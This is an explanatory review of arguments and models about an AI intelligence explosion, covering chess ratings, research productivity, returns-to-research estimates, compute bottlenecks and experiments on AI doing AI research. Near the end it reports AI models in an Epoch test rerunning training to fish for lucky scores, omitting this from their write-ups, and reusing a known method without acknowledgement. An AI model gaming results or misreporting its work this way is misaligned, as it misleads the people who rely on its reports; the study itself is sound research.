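Software improved as well. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program for ordinary PCs. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. Rybka was rated 3,202 with a fifth of that computing power. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that better algorithms can substitute for a large increase in hardware.

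Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings. But algorithms improved over the same decades as computing power, so this figure may include gains that came from better software. They also cite a finding that a modern chess program running on a single PC from 1994 could have matched Kasparov.

### Steady progress or diminishing returns

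Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess against Good's claim that machines designing machines would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion. Writing for CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after a time *T* grows like

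*T* log *T*

which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten thought it very plausible that machine design has returns like these, but he said nobody could know for sure.

Some of Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. He replied in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that one can always convert one kind of growth into the other. He imagined a rating called "ExpElo", the exponential of a player's Elo rating. It gives exactly the same predictions about who will win, but its graph curves upwards where the Elo graph is straight.

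The formula behind Elo makes this concrete. A player who is *d* points ahead should win points in the ratio

10^(*d*/400) to 1

so a gain of 73 points multiplies that ratio by about 1.5. The results for chess therefore fit three different descriptions:

| Measure | Effect of doubling the computing | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | Rises by 73 points | Steady progress |
| Ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent | Multiplies by 1.5 | Exponential growth, if computing grows exponentially |
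| Elo gained from each extra operation | Halves | Diminishing returns |

Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 points wide. One reader objected that game results only establish which player is better, so any numbers assigned to the ranking are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably true of chess, but said it was not true of tasks with a natural measure, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly.

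The rate of progress in current AI also looks different depending on the measure. The post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares two measures. Progress looks like a shallow straight line on an index of general capability, but it looks explosive on the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. If ability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress in AI before it.

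Whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends on how much each gain speeds up the next one, and no choice of scale for measuring the gains settles that. Chess programs do not write chess programs, so a program's rating could rise by a thousand points without making its programmers any faster. The chess record therefore contains almost no information about this feedback.

Chess also has a ceiling. Felten considers a player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves in games of fifty moves. Against a perfect opponent, she plays about half her games without a mistake and scores half the points in those. She therefore scores at least a quarter of the points overall, which puts her at most 200 Elo points below perfection. He cites an estimate that perfect play would be rated about 3,600, while the best programs in early 2018 were rated 3,400 to 3,500. Growth in playing strength would therefore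 have to stop soon, whatever scale is used to measure it. AI research presumably has limits too, but nobody has been able to calculate where they are.

### Chips and the cost of new ideas

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a trend called Moore's law. Yudkowsky points out that Intel's research spending also grew exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips. He infers that since human engineers kept up this pace without thinking any faster, engineers who ran on the chips they designed should exceed it.

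Thorstad draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same industry. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. People catch the easy fish first, and the rest take longer. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept Moore's law going only by devoting far more people and money to it. Other fields show the same pattern. For each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

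Thorstad adds that advances get harder because of the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AIs would not remove the difficulty. This is a good reason to expect each advance in AI to take more work than the last, but a better AI could also do more work, so it might still keep up.

From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the effort needed to keep up that pace rose eighteenfold, or only about 14% per doubling. If the engineers' own speed had also doubled each time, they could have done far more than the extra work required, and each doubling would have come sooner than the last. But much of the effort went into factories, equipment and physical experiments, which faster thinking cannot speed up to the same extent.

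The US economy as a whole looks much less favourable to an explosion. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by only 1.41%. But Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found in *Estimating Idea Production* that these data are much weaker evidence than they seem. Effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that 67 years of figures are about as informative as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and his colleagues could not rule out that the measured research effort had no influence on productivity. They think a similar criticism applies to Bloom's other cases.

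One difficulty is deciding which research to count. Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of light, but that price depended on technologies ranging from electric generators to LEDs, and they did not know how to add up the relevant research. They reported only the cases they were most confident in.

Erdil and colleagues got clearer results from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Its algorithmic efficiency rose by about 0.83 doublings for each doubling of research effort, so returns diminished slightly. Much of the gain came in a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Developing Stockfish is probably more like AI research than developing drugs or crops is, because it involves improving software that can be tested quickly.

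### Bottlenecks, limits and growth assumptions

Diminishing returns are one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt. He also argues that the prediction of sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs unusually good evidence. Many things grow rapidly for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

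Progress may also be limited by its slowest component. Thorstad suggests that methods such as search and neural networks might already be close to the best possible, because people have worked on them for so long. This is doubtful for neural networks, because the computing power needed to train AI has fallen rapidly. His argument that hardware could limit progress is stronger, since mines, factories and power stations all take time to build.

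Hardware progress also faces physical and financial limits. Packing more transistors into the same space produces more heat, new chip plants cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad concludes that any route to better AI will eventually meet obstacles like these. That is almost certainly true, but a takeoff could far exceed human ability before then, and it could run for some time on software improvements alone.

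His last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing capacity. He relies on the study by Thompson and colleagues and adds an example. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks few people would accept.

Thorstad also criticizes two philosophers' arguments for the intelligence explosion. One of them, Chalmers, supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains would stay proportional through many generations of machines. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to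 design a computer, so the example does not connect intelligence with skill at design.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is more mathematical:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that the capacity of AI systems had doubled every 18 months while people put in a roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds more units than the last, so recalcitrance must have been falling. If the AI then supplies the effort itself, its intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

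Thorstad rejects both assumptions, because effort was not constant and capacity is not intelligence. Correcting for effort matters less than he suggests. Over the 21 doublings of Moore's law, capacity grew at least two-millionfold while effort grew eighteenfold, so the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity still fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. His case against Bostrom therefore rests almost entirely on correcting for the difference between capacity and intelligence. That correction is reasonable, but its size depends heavily on how one measures intelligence, as chess shows.

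### The curve of capability

Some sceptics go further and treat all of these cases as examples of one rule, the "curve of capability". Under this rule, each further gain takes about as many resources as all the previous gains together, so progress requires doubling the resources again and again. Doubling a computer's memory makes about as much difference today as it did in the 1980s, though it now takes thousands of times as much memory. A program that takes two years to write can do noticeably more than one that takes a year, but a single extra day adds nothing noticeable. Animals' abilities also seem to follow the rule, from worms with hundreds of neurons to mammals with billions.

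Humans are the obvious exception, because a brain only three or four times larger led to control of the planet. Defenders of the rule answer that apes already had excellent vision, movement and social skills, so adding the one missing ability, using symbols, completed a highly developed system. They see no comparable gap in AI, because researchers have worked on every promising approach. Other species also had no way to copy the human brain's new design, whereas engineers routinely copy one another's inventions.

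The rule that each doubling brings the same gain is ambiguous, because the gain could be the same amount or the same percentage. If the amount is the same, self-improvement slows almost to nothing, as in the fizzle. If the percentage is the same, the outcome depends on its size. New algorithms can also break the pattern. In 1977 experts expected that factoring a particular 129-digit number would take quadrillions of years, but a team did it in 1994, largely because mathematicians had found better methods.

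Yudkowsky's main reply is that all the technology in the historical record came from people with essentially the same brains. Farming, science and computers made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to improve all three. He therefore expects an AI's growth curve to rise well above the human one, even if the problems are equally hard.

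This argument identifies a real difference but overstates how constant the researchers have been. Chip engineers have long used each generation of computers to design the next, and their software, training and scientific knowledge have improved too. The historical curve already includes that feedback, and the result was steady exponential growth, not an explosion. The feedback excluded only the part of research that people still did in their heads. How much progress speeds up when machines do that part too depends on how much it was slowing the rest.

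### Choosing which history to compare

Hanson prefers to predict from past transitions in economic growth. He counts perhaps four: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He estimates from the sizes of the earlier jumps that after another one, the world economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. The futurist Ray Kurzweil started from Moore's law. In 2001 Yudkowsky asked him why his chart showed the same trend continuing after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the ability of the minds designing them. Someone else online grouped the whole idea with predictions that a new world is coming, and said those had a success rate of zero.

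Yudkowsky accepts that past cases are a good guide when the new case closely resembles them. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than by imagining the details. But when everyone picks a different comparison, he takes this as a sign that the new case is too unlike the old ones. He wants to model the causes of growth and explain why brains, chess programs and chips improved in different ways, rather than choose one curve.

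He takes this approach from the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a statistical pattern can break down when the conditions behind it change. Governments had seen that unemployment was low when inflation was high. When the US central bank tried to exploit this by allowing more inflation, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship no longer held. Replacing human researchers with AIs would change the conditions behind every curve in the historical record.

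Hanson objects that such models are too easy to invent. He would trust a new concept only after it had proved useful on familiar problems. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and says his own gives only vague, qualitative predictions. His model depends most on how much faster research goes when the researchers themselves improve. Human brains have changed too little for the historical record to contain measurements of this, so the evidence has to come from AIs doing research.

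## Growth models: when feedback runs away and when it fades

Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of further splits each split atom causes. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong essay *Why AI may not foom*, he pointed out that one extra brick of uranium can raise *k* from 0.9994, at which the reaction dies out, to 1.0006, at which it keeps growing.

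The essay objects that this gives no time scale. The reaction in Enrico Fermi's first reactor doubled every two minutes. With *k* at 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons, so a generation must have lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If a generation of AI research took a month, a doubling at the same *k* would take 96 years.

*Why AI may not foom* proposes steady exponential growth instead. An AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers together should make progress at the rate they do. If it arrived after 80 years of research, another year of work would improve its software by about 1.3%, and the software's quality would take more than fifty years to double. But this calculation assumes that quality is proportional to the years of work behind the software, and the slow growth follows from that assumption. Recently, developers have needed only about a third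 as much computation each year as the year before to train a model of a given ability. At that pace, an AI that matched all those developers together would double its efficiency in under eight months.

### The standard model

Suppose an AI improves its own software in tiers, starting with the easiest improvements, and each tier doubles the software's quality. After finishing a tier, the AI works twice as fast. If each tier needs twice as much work as the one before, every tier takes the same amount of time. If the work less than doubles, progress speeds up, and if it more than doubles, progress slows down.

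Economists express this with an equation adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research drives technology. Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much useful work AIs can do with a fixed amount of computing, and let *E* be the research effort. The growth rate of software is then

*c* · *E*^λ · *S*^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.68 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by 29% for the same effort.

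When people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AIs do all of it on a fixed stock of computers, doubling *S* doubles the work they can do, so *E* is proportional to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to

*S*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*, so the dividing line is *r* = 1.

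Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ = 0.75 and the first doubling takes a year. If β = 0.5, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before. Software becomes a thousand times better in 5.2 years and passes every finite level by about 6.3 years, the sum of the infinite series of doubling times. If β = 1, *r* is 0.75 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. The tenth doubling takes nearly five years, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 25.

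No real program can become infinitely good, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. Also, *r* alone does not determine the speed. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, *r* is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and the whole series takes about 15 years instead of 6.3.

### The objection from computational complexity

In 2014 Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued that *r* must be low, though he did not use the term. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes his argument. Naam observed that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule, *N*. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to *N*². If designing intelligence were also an *N*² problem, he wrote, an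 AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design "a new AI that is only 70% as intelligent as itself".

Naam's 70% figure is √2 divided by 2. It is based on the assumption that the team can only match its own intelligence, which contradicts his example, where the team has built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. If that AI did twice the team's work in the same time, it would build a successor at 2.83 times the team's level, or 1.41 times its own. The next two generations would reach 3.36 and 3.67 times the team's level, and the series would level off at 4.

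Naam's follow-up post did describe a series in which intelligence levels off at 4. A reader had graphed the growth of intelligence under various assumptions, and in almost every case where difficulty rose faster than intelligence, there was no runaway. But the series levels off only if every AI has the same length of time and starts its design from nothing. If each AI can build on earlier work, intelligence keeps rising by the same amount every year. In the growth equation, an *N*² problem has λ = 1 and β = 2, so *r* is 0.5, and Naam was right that there is no explosion, but only because he assumed a low *r*.

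Gwern answers a broader version of the argument, in which most tasks belong to difficult complexity classes, so even the best AI will solve only slightly larger problems than people can, gain slightly larger rewards and make little difference to the world. Gwern replies that the theorems mostly concern exact answers to the worst cases. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is extremely hard in general, yet people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Chess and Go are computationally hard too, yet programs beat all human players at both.

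The theorems also don't account for how fast a particular machine or program runs, which can differ greatly between two minds facing the same problem. An AI could also obtain more hardware, which Naam's calculation held fixed.

These replies refute the claim that complexity theory will keep AIs close to the human level, but they do not show that *r* is above 1. Growth from extra hardware also would not be a software explosion. Since nobody has proved how hard designing intelligence is, researchers have to estimate *r* from the record of AI research.

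### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing λ or β. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software settles at *r* times that rate, so dividing software's growth rate by that of research effort gives *r*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones, including the chess estimate by Erdil and colleagues, two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and one from the Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

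| Source | Field | Estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1. The others allow for either an explosion or a fizzle.

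Davidson and Houlden reached their figure by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 from the research group Epoch AI. They doubled it because efficient training also makes models more capable, then raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because computing for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse over time. Several of these adjustments are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Without the first doubling, the same steps would end at about 0.6.

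Tadepalli estimates *r* by dividing an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year by a research growth rate of 0.86. Both are logarithmic rates, on which 0.69 is one doubling a year. The research rate comes from staff counts at AI companies, and the efficiency rate combines four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. Using only the highest of these would give an *r* of about 1.4, and only the lowest about 0.1.

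The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale.

This matters because a software explosion would have to happen on fixed hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the danger with an extreme case, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is the computing used for training, and capability equals

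min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

Better algorithms then stop helping as soon as *A* exceeds *T*. But researchers may have found mostly improvements that work at large scale because they expected ever larger training runs. If hardware stopped growing, they might look for other kinds.

### The compute bottleneck

The estimates based on staff counts also leave out computing power. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, which has let researchers run many more experiments, so some of the progress credited to extra staff probably came from extra computing.

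The standard model can include both. Let *L* be research labour, whether human or AI, and *K* the computing available for experiments. A constant-elasticity function combines them into research effort:

*E* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on computing, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable. If ρ is negative, they are complements, like lorries and drivers, so adding much more of one helps little without more of the other.

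When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. The second term disappears, and research effort approaches

γ^(1/ρ) · *K*

This is a fixed multiple of *K*, however large *L* becomes. A million more AI researchers cannot raise it.

How low the cap is depends heavily on ρ. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 for complements. If *L* and *K* start out equal and γ is 0.5, the effects of extra labour are:

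| σ | Effort after a thousandfold rise in labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 2 | 266 times | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for an explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, labour contributes only part of the effort, so (1 − γ)λ must exceed β. The earlier example with *r* at 1.5 would then have an effective *r* of 0.75 and would fade. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

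Even a capped process could produce a large jump before it reaches its cap. If σ is 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labour would still multiply research effort by 17. A compute bottleneck can therefore prevent unlimited acceleration and still allow several years' progress in a single year.

Both sides have reasonable arguments. More researchers could choose experiments more carefully, or use small experiments to learn what they would otherwise test at large scale. But someone eventually has to check whether an idea works in a large model, and that takes computing capacity.

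Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies buy. When computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company should use more of it per researcher, and they can infer σ from the size of the change. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. When they counted raw computing, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes a bottleneck unlikely. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

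The second approach is more realistic if ideas have to be tested near full scale, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, which implies that the number of large experiments never changed. They based the ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But an Epoch AI estimate for the same year suggests that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The staff counts also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

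Cunningham and colleagues suggest better ways to measure σ. A company could randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing. More cheaply, it could ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### How large the jump might be

Davidson's first model, from 2023, includes spending on both hardware and software, and AIs that can do only part of the work. Davidson defines takeoff as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. The median estimate is 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson also gave about a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate even without more hardware, probably until software was a hundred to a thousand times better.

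Davidson and Houlden begin their 2025 model at full automation. They imagine a company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, while its hardware stays the same. They estimate a 60% chance that this would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, when hardware and software each contributed about half.

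The model needs an initial speed-up, a value for *r*, a measure of duplicated work and a limit on how good software can get. After each doubling of software, the time for the next one is multiplied by

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

where *p* is λ times the share of progress due to labour. The median assumptions are *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 1.2, and *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit.

At these values the feedback is weak. The first doubling takes about 11 days, and each of the next few is only slightly quicker. After about eight doublings, progress is only about 17% faster than at the start, and it then begins to slow because *r* has fallen below 1. The formula gives around 26 doublings in the first year, equivalent to a little over three years of recent progress. If software kept improving at its initial speed, there would be 32. So in the median case, the jump comes almost entirely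 from the initial speed-up.

Davidson and Houlden assumed this speed-up would be 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They based this partly on a survey of five researchers and partly on an economic calculation that used their own assumptions about λ and labour's share. They say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ. They also assumed that σ equals 1, which excludes the fixed cap on research effort.

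The limit on software is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden assume that training could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after full automation. They compare AI training with human learning and then guess how much better than a human brain a learning system could be, which they acknowledge involves "a fair amount of guesswork". The limit matters most for extreme outcomes, because ten years of progress in one year would require *r* to stay high for a long time.

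New AIs also take time to train. If progress accelerates, a company has to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of the model that includes this constraint, and the results barely changed.

Research could also grow rapidly without a software explosion if hardware keeps growing. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing available to run AIs grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing needed to run an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold. The number of such AIs could therefore grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% growth in human research effort. If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year, the total would be about 13 times as large by the end. This assumes that the trends continue once AIs reach human level and that AIs can take over all the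 work.

### Efficiency and capability

A single value of *r* implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work AIs can do with a given amount of computing, from capability, which is the share of research tasks they can do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 for substitution between tasks. At that value, AIs that can do half of all research tasks can raise research output only about sixfold, however many AIs there are, while AIs that can do 90% of the tasks can raise it about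 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days after 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, and that the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks resemble those of real research tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

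On these assumptions, the returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1 for an explosion, although the 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22 extends below it. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs, both values exceeded 1 in 49% of them. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more informative results are that efficiency was the lower of the two values in 80% of the draws, and that uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

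The model leaves out the need for computing to run experiments, which would make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out the possibility that AIs will become much better than any human at choosing what to research, which would make an explosion more likely. Because people always keep some share of the tasks in the model, it cannot describe what happens after full automation.

### Is the feedback strong enough already?

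Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small improvement in today's models speeds up research on the next ones. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score using Ho and colleagues' method. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They take *r* to be 1, because efficiency, staff and computing have each roughly tripled every year. For growth to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must then roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

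They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required about a ninefold increase. The true figure is probably below 9%, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster work by engineers does not speed up research by the same amount.

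But the gain per point could have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the first eight points had made staff only 1.2 times as productive, each of the last eight would have raised productivity by about 15%, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and do not rule out that feedback will soon become self-sustaining.

Even if the feedback is strong at first, it might soon weaken. If training has two equally expensive parts and AIs can improve only one of them, making that part free would only double overall efficiency. AIs may also improve mainly at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster. In that case, the feedback could accelerate AI research without producing superintelligence.

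The gain per point is the least certain number in the calculation. Companies do not publish how much of their research budget they spend running AI researchers. In surveys, staff estimate how much faster they work with AI, but not how much each new model speeds them up compared with the previous one. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial, which could compare research teams that use models of different ability.

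## Experiments on whether AI can do AI research

The growth models assume that AIs can take over AI research, which includes finding better methods. More computing capacity does not itself supply better methods, but it can make it possible to run the experiments that lead to them. Researchers have begun to test whether AIs can use computing capacity to find better methods by giving them a research problem and a budget, then leaving them to work alone.

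*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which a model has to invent a training technique as good as one that people recently published and that the model has never seen. Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which helps a model learn from its mistakes, as the technique to match. If training marks an answer only as right or wrong, a model learns nothing from a hard problem until it happens to solve it. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* explains that with SDPO, the model reads the feedback on a failed attempt and predicts what it should have written. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it makes those predictions without the feedback.

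Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, cut them off from the internet and told them to beat a strong existing method. It scored them by how much of SDPO's gain over that method they achieved. Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar training times and excluded gains that the task's rules didn't allow, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

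Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. An AI that accepted reports like these from itself could go through many rounds of self-improvement without getting any better.

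Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better but still fell short of its results. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it, although it had searched the code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. The models had trouble making a known idea work, so a shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle.

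SDPO is a demanding comparison, because it is a published success and most human projects with a similar budget produce nothing as good. In this test, the models could not match a good research team on one problem, but they may have been no worse than a typical one. Owen and Bye also think models from a year earlier would have scored far lower.

### Two unpublished papers

Epoch's agents had a score to raise, but much research has none, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked that paper's authors to grade what it wrote. One question was about the personas that language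 models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data can detect that new data differ from the old.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for graphics processors. The authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing very hard to follow.

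The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small or artificial data sets and dropped them when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion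 "a huge leap".

Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, so more money would not have helped. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concluded that computing was not the bottleneck for research agents. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. According to R&D World, the agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused. It otherwise made nearly all the same mistakes.

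The agents could also ask other AIs to review their drafts. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it found many of the flaws that the human graders later criticized. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. If such reviews are reliable, developers could use them as a reward signal to train better AI researchers, and progress might be quick. Kirgis and colleagues could not determine whether the reviews were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

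Unlike Epoch's agents, these agents did not inflate their results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be partly because they had no single metric to improve.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Blind review avoids the second problem, and a few AI-written papers have passed it. Three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 were submitted to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

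It is also unclear how much AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind. Much of the development work may consist of improving metrics that a computer can check. AIs can speed up that work without being able to lead a project, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that they already are speeding it up.

### How long a task can an AI finish?

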